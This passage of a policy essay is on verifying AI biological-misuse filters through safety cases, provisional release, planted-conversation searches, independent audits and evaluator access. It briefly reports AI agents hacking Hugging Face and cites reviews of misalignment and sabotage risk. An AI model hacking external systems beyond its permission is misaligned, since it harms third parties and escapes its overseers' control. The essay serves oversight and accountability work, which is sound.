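METR's reviews of other parts of Anthropic's Risk Report show that reviewers can accept a safety case's conclusion but reject its argument. Jurkovic and colleagues did so in their October review of the company's case on misalignment. A commitment that relies on a safety case should require reviewers to accept the argument as well, because a developer that is right for the wrong reasons may use the same reasoning when its next model is more dangerous.

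Review can also improve a safety case before anyone passes or fails it. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the reviewers asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions.

Under provisional release, the developer would have to find out how many dangerous requests got through in real use. Developers publish hardly any figures on this, so most current filters would reach the deadline with an undetermined result. Anthropic could probably do better by letting an outsider search customer conversations the way it searched the contractors' exchanges.

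| Standard | Fentanyl program | Anthropic's biological filters |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Pass, unless the auditor checked that the penalties were working | Fail on contractor platforms for eleven months |
| Leadership judgment | Probably pass | Pass |
| Fixed test | Pass on knowledge, fail on tolerance | Depends on the pass mark |
| Reviewed safety case | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Provisional release | Fail by 2014, or an early discovery of the problem | Undetermined without a search of real conversations |

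Provisional release is the best of the five options, but it needs the other four. A fixed test should decide whether the release can begin, and regular installation checks should cover every platform. A safety case should justify the choice of measures. The company's leaders should be able to stop a release that has passed the test, but not approve one that has failed.

### Does strict proof ask too much?

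One objection to strict proof is that it delays useful products. Delay can do serious harm, as it did to patients who went without clozapine. If developers had to prove before release that fewer than 1 in 10,000 expert teams could beat a filter, they would have to test it with about 30,000 teams and would never release anything. Provisional release requires much less at the start. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in under three weeks, although more time would have been better.

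A developer can also delay only the dangerous part of a release. It could release a model that refuses nearly all advanced biology questions, then relax the filter as evidence comes in. Anthropic did something like this with Fable 5, whose biology filter became much less strict after release. This approach restricts biologists most, so the developer should give vetted researchers access early.

The objection about competitors is more serious. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside checks will always cost something. If only some companies agree to them, the careful ones pay while the public is still exposed to the careless ones. The researchers hope that passing an audit will win customers, especially governments and regulated industries. Without audits, a careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one for less money.

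Customers may well pay for evidence that a model won't leak their data or break their software. They have less reason to pay for evidence that it won't help a stranger make a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on other people. For this kind of risk, the law has to impose the same duty on every developer.

Until it does, companies will want an exception like OpenAI's, which a less careful competitor can trigger. An exception can be reasonable if an outsider confirms the facts, but it should apply only to the pass mark. A competitor's recklessness may justify a weaker filter, but the company should still measure how often that filter fails.

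Some evidence can't exist before release. Nobody can count the dangerous requests that a filter misses in real use until people are using it. Under provisional release, the developer has to provide that evidence later. But a developer that publishes a model's weights has to meet the full standard beforehand. And if one failure could kill thousands of people, the developer shouldn't wait for casualties to learn whether a safeguard works. It should start with a small group of users and count the dangerous answers they receive.

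### One promise written twice

A typical commitment might read:

> We will not release a model that could help people make biological weapons unless adequate safeguards are in place. We will test these safeguards rigorously and monitor them after release.

Because the developer decides what "adequate" and "rigorously" mean, it could keep this promise with almost any filter. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly complains that companies' claims about keeping AI under human control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR and has tried to check such claims.

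Here is the same promise with the details filled in, using example figures for an imaginary developer whose users have 10 million conversations a day.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Harm | A user gets usable help with making a biological agent that could kill at least 1,000 people. An answer is usable if outside biologists find at least half the detail that the model gives with its safeguards off. |
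| Threat | People with basic training in biology, up to $30,000 and three months to spend, including those who copy or buy a jailbreak. Government weapons programs are excluded. |
| Where it applies | Everywhere the model runs, including contractor platforms and internal tests. |
| Measure before release | Ten outside teams spend four weeks and up to $30,000 each trying to get answers to 20 secret questions. They keep trying for two months after release. |
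| Pass mark before release | No team gets usable answers to more than two questions. The filter wrongly refuses at most 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations and 1 in 50 harmless questions from biologists. |
| Measure after release | The evaluator searches every conversation from the first 60 days, after secretly planting 200 in which someone gets dangerous help. |
| Pass mark after release | The search finds at least 180 of the planted conversations and no more than two real users who got usable help. |
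| Tester | An evaluator that a public body selects and pays, using fees from all developers. The company can correct errors of fact but can't block the verdict. |
| Date | The evaluator publishes the verdict within 90 days of release, every six months after that, and after any major change to the model or filter. |
| If the safeguard fails | Within 48 hours, the developer limits advanced biology help to vetted researchers. If the safeguard does not pass again within 30 days, the developer withdraws the model. |
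| If the result is undetermined | The developer accepts no new customers for 30 days while the evaluator gets the missing evidence. After that, the result counts as a failure. |

People could object to almost every number in this table, which is an advantage over the vague version. A biologist could argue that 1 in 50 harmless questions is too many to refuse, and a security expert could argue that ten teams are too few. The security expert would have a point, because even if all ten teams fail, up to 26% of similar teams might succeed. Passing the first test is therefore only enough for a provisional release.

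The planted conversations show how much the search misses. If it finds 180 of the 200, it catches about 90%, so finding two real cases would suggest there are two or three in total. This works only if the planted conversations are as well disguised as real ones, so the evaluator should write some of them using the best tricks from the attack tests. The evaluator should also plant some on every platform. Then, if the search leaves out the contractors' conversations, the evaluator will notice because the ones planted there will be missing too.

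A search this large is possible. The first 60 days would produce about 600 million conversations, and Anthropic has searched 481 million transcripts looking for test models that had reached the internet. Users would lose some privacy. The evaluator could run the search monthly, so the developer would not have to keep conversations longer than 30 days, which is how long Anthropic already keeps data from its most capable models.

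The detailed commitment is limited to a promise that the developer can be caught breaking. It doesn't include a reduction in biological attacks, because there have been too few attacks for anyone to show that the number had fallen.

### When nobody can tell whether the safeguard works

In both FDA counts, more than a third of the programs had no verdict, and their drugs generally stayed on sale, so the FDA in effect treated an undetermined result much like a pass.

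A company that can keep selling its product after an undetermined result has an incentive to run too small a study. Suppose a commitment allows a filter to miss at most 1% of a large set of independent test attacks, and the evaluator reaches a verdict only with 95% confidence. A company suspects that its filter misses 3%. If it pays for only 50 tests, the result will be undetermined about 81% of the time, because so few tests can rarely distinguish 3% from 1%. If it pays for 4,000 tests, the filter will almost certainly fail.

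If an undetermined result counts as a failure, the incentive is reversed:

| Tests | Chance that a good filter, which misses 0.5%, passes | Chance that a bad filter, which misses 3%, passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 22% | About 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 79% | Almost 0% |
| 4,000 | 98% | Almost 0% |

With 50 tests, even a perfect score can't show that the miss rate is below 1%. With 4,000, a filter can miss up to 29 attacks and still pass. This gives companies a strong reason to fix a bad filter before testing it and to pay for a large study of a good one.

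This rule can be unfair. An undetermined result does not show that anyone was harmed, and the evidence may be late because an evaluator fell ill or a launch was postponed. A short extension would cover most such cases. It would be worse to punish the developer for lacking evidence that can't exist, such as a measured fall in biological attacks, so the commitment should include only measurements that someone has already shown to be feasible.

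Provisional releases could also become permanent because nobody dares to end them. In Europe, most planned evaluations of drug safeguards are still unfinished when the drug's authorization comes up for renewal. Withdrawing a popular AI model would disrupt millions of people who use it for ordinary work, and a regulator might accept one excuse after another to avoid that. The example therefore starts with a smaller penalty that applies automatically, because regulators are more likely to let a developer lose its biology customers than all its customers.

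### Who should judge?

The companies that made the fentanyl drugs also ran their safety program and wrote the reports on it. In an editorial published alongside the 2019 JAMA study, Sarpatwari and Curfman called for three reforms, which Brennan quotes:

1. The FDA should design REMS programs with input from manufacturers, "not vice versa". A neutral third party should run them, and the FDA should pay it with new fees.
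2. The FDA should make the assessments public.
3. The FDA should be more assertive in asking for specific analyses and in changing the strictest parts of a program when the results are worrying.

A regulator probably shouldn't design AI filters, because attackers change their methods too quickly and developers know their own systems best. But the other half of the first reform would work well for AI. A neutral body would run the tests, and a fee on all developers would pay for them. Because the evaluator wouldn't depend on any one company for its income, it could give a company a bad result without losing that income.

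It was hard to learn about the fentanyl program, which shows why the second reform is needed. According to AJMC, the editorial criticized the FDA for battling the researchers over documents for five years. Pink Sheet's *Drug Safety* reports that the FDA has since proposed publishing summaries of REMS assessments, including its own conclusions. Summaries would help, but a short one might leave out a fact like the 6% response to the fentanyl surveys.

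Canada has similar problems. According to *Risk management plans and drug safety in Canada*, manufacturers design and run the plans there. In 79% of cases, the public learns only that the regulator, Health Canada, reviewed the plan and found it acceptable. One manufacturer developed a course under its drug's brand name, and some provinces require health care professionals to take it before they can prescribe the treatment.

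The third reform matters most for AI, because evidence is little use if nobody can act on it. In the United States, no agency has general authority to block a model whose safeguards fail. A company could partly make up for this by putting a detailed commitment in the framework that California requires it to publish and follow. It could then be fined for breaking the commitment, although it could still rewrite the framework.

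### The case for independent audits

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to get secure access to secret evidence and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as financial auditors do. They argue that publishing more information isn't enough, because some evidence has to stay secret and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models, which would gain influence and perhaps income from such a system. Their argument is still good, since Anthropic's fourth test incident was found only while the company was gathering transcripts for METR.

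One proposal for auditing AI companies has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. The second level, the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access and covers risks across the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

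These levels would make an audit's result much easier to interpret. Without them, "the auditor found no problems" could mean that the auditor read the company's report or searched the company's servers for evidence that the report was false.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors' findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, which can happen within days or weeks. METR (2026) takes a similar view about misalignment, and considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than a single assessment when a model is released. Developers need both regular assessments and one at each release for a misuse filter, since attackers may be able to get more dangerous help from each new model.

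To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would prevent companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. Another body would accredit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees US financial auditors.

Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature. Auditors need a precise claim to check and a standard to check it against, and neither exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and other scientists could judge whether the evaluators were any good.

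This argument is strong for loss of control but weaker for misuse filters, where testers already have ways to measure jailbreaks and wrongful refusals. A precise commitment about filters would give auditors something to check.

### What evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators' access improved a lot during 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for a pilot study (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). In the summer, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In October, six METR evaluators began working inside Anthropic with access similar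 to an employee's (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

The right to publish matters as much as access, and the terms have varied:

- Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of its misalignment claims, though it didn't.
- The evaluators now inside Anthropic can publish their conclusions without a veto, according to Boero.
- In November's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company could remove any non-public information. METR could say when this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was missing.

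A veto is unacceptable in a test that decides whether a company has kept its promise. Even if the company never uses it, readers can't know whether the evaluator softened the report to avoid a veto. The right to remove information is harder to judge. Anthropic said it made the cuts in November to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. But METR thought much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers often couldn't judge whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

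A detailed commitment reduces this problem. An evaluator can report that a search found 184 of 200 planted conversations and one real case without helping attackers beat the filter or competitors build a better model. The company should therefore have no right to remove the result for any pass mark. It could still ask to remove the attack methods, and the evaluator should say how much was removed and why.

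What financial ties evaluators may have to the companies they evaluate is also unsettled. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't own shares in those companies or depend on them financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. That is better than taking fees, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work could still lose that permission by writing a harsh report.

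Anthropic has also made the consulting firm Accenture one of its evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work, and that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. The investment could produce many badly needed skilled evaluators. But a firm with that much invested in a partnership may be reluctant to embarrass its partner, so it should not be the only judge of whether Anthropic has kept a promise.

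Evaluators also depend on employees who will speak to them openly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." But ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Korbak's claim that the reason given was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety.

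OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They should also put in writing what employees can share with them, and let evaluators complain to someone outside the company if it punishes an employee for answering a question.
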